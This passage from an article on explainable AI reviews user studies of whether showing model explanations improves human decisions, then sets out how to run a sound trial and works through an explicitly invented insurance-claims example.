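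These explanations were arguments for an answer. The sum inside an additive model is less persuasive, but the apartment experiments suggest it can still mislead in several ways. The weights take up attention that people might otherwise give to the unusual number of bathrooms. People who understand the model can also work out its inflated price themselves, and that number may then anchor their own estimate. Most importantly, the explanation is exact even when the prediction is wrong. The model has no term for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so nothing on the screen looks wrong, and the reader has to think of what is missing.

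Greater agreement can look like better judgment if a trial reports only average accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested more detailed advice and written explanations from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Across its conditions, each percentage point gained in accepting correct advice came with a loss of 0.88 points in rejecting wrong advice. Simply agreeing more often would give a loss of 1. The effect on overall accuracy is still positive:

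$$0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 0.88 = 0.53 \text{ points}.$$

### Whether people decide better

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent evidence for interpretable models. The researchers randomly assigned 705 people to get no help, a predicted label alone, a label with six concepts, or a label with concepts they could change. Participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent in one study and told two species of sparrow apart in the other. The model was right on eight of each person's ten items.

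| Help | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label alone | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts did not significantly improve their overall accuracy over showing the label alone in either study. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). This is the opposite of the apartment result, so showing a model's structure doesn't always make its mistakes harder to notice. Six yes-or-no concepts may be easier to check against an email than a set of weights is to check against an apartment.

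About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When they were excluded, the group's accuracy on birds rose to 86%, significantly above the label-only group (p = 0.049). However, people who choose to use a feature may be more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study, but that was a different task. The people who did change concepts also gave the model lower ratings on one of eight trust questions, so interaction can reduce trust as well as raise it.

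Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found a similar gap between agreement and accuracy. Among 104 people playing blackjack, those who changed concepts agreed with the model more often (86.7% against 77.1%) but weren't significantly more accurate. In a separate study of 12 dermatology doctors and trainees, those who changed concepts agreed with the model's first answer less often than the others did, at a rate close to the model's true accuracy. Their diagnoses were about as accurate as the others' (78.6% correct against 78.0%). Both studies had very small groups.

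Seeing how a model works may not persuade people to use it either. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict bicycle rentals with an additive model. Showing its curves didn't significantly increase the number who chose to use it, but letting people adjust its predictions did.

### Whether design or training removes the effect

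The display may have caused the apartment results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with 800 more people, showing some of them a message that pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less than those who didn't when there was no message, but the difference was not significant when the message appeared. Visible weights also did no harm in an earlier experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model.

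Both results support the reply, but the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. A real system would need to detect unusual cases automatically, and it would miss some and give false warnings about ordinary ones. Asking people for their own estimate first requires no detector, but it takes longer.

Another option is to hide the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult items, including 76 that the AI had got wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers helped only on items it had got right. Giving people smaller parts of the task without the AI's answers didn't produce this imbalance.

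The evidence that training helps is weaker. Kaur and colleagues gave every participant a tutorial, and most still misunderstood the charts. People who had used machine learning for longer were less willing to deploy the model, but that doesn't show what a short course would do. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports that people who spent longer on a tutorial tended to answer more accurately. Careful people may both spend longer on the tutorial and answer more accurately, so only randomly assigning people to different amounts of training would settle whether training helps.

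### How to run a sound trial

1. Choose a real task and recruit people who do it. A trial on bird photos may not predict how radiologists will behave.
2. Plant faults with known answers among ordinary cases, as developers do when they test a tool without users. Count false alarms too, or someone who distrusts everything will score perfectly.
3. Randomly assign people to no tool, the prediction alone, or the prediction with its explanation. For a data-inspection tool, the control group should get the same data, the same time and its usual software.
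4. Score decisions separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. If people give an estimate $u_1$ before seeing the model's prediction $m$ and $u_2$ afterwards, the weight of advice is $|u_2-u_1|/|m-u_1|$. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1.1 million after a prediction of $1.2 million has a weight of 0.75. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists this and other measures, such as how often people switch their answer.
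5. Test whether people can predict the model on separate cases, since making that guess may influence their own estimate.
6. Ask for opinions as well, but don't use them in place of decisions. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) had seven data scientists try a tool for editing additive models, then gave them a usability survey and an interview. This can reveal a confusing button, but not whether the edits improve a model.
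7. Record the time spent. The ProtoPNet studies in *HIVE* took 13.6 minutes on average, against 6.9 for Grad-CAM.
8. Fix the sample size and analysis in advance, keep people in their assigned group, and report exclusions by group. In the bird study by Bogani and colleagues, failed attention checks removed 130 people from the group without help but only 9 from the group that could change concepts.

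Such trials can be inexpensive. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for one study with 50 participants, though designing the task takes time and skill, and hiring experts costs more.

### A worked example

Suppose 300 insurance assessors each judge 20 claims, with 100 assessors in each group. The model is right on 16 claims and wrong on 4 planted ones. The results are invented:

| Measure | No model | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
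|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the model's output on other claims | Not tested | 50% | 80% |
| Correct when the model is right | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Correct when the model is wrong | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| Correct overall | 69% | 78% | 79% |
| Time per claim | 40 seconds | 45 seconds | 70 seconds |

The explanation raises understanding by 30 percentage points and lowers error detection by 15. Overall accuracy hardly changes, because the planted claims are only a fifth of the total:

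$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 35\% = 79\%.$$

With 2,000 decisions in each group, a one-point difference is well within the margin of error. The fall in error detection is larger than its margin of error, which would be about 14 points even if each assessor's four answers on the planted claims were all right or all wrong.

Whether to use the explanation depends on how often the real model fails. If $w$ is the share of claims it gets wrong, the explanation changes overall accuracy by

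$$5(1-w) - 15w = 5 - 20w$$

percentage points. That is a gain of 4 points if the model is wrong on 5% of claims, and a loss if it is wrong on more than 25%. The cost of each mistake matters too. At the trial's error rate, if missing a model error costs three times as much as any other mistake, the total cost for 20 claims is 8.4 units with the prediction alone and 9.4 with the explanation. The company would then pay for an extra 25 seconds per claim and get worse results.
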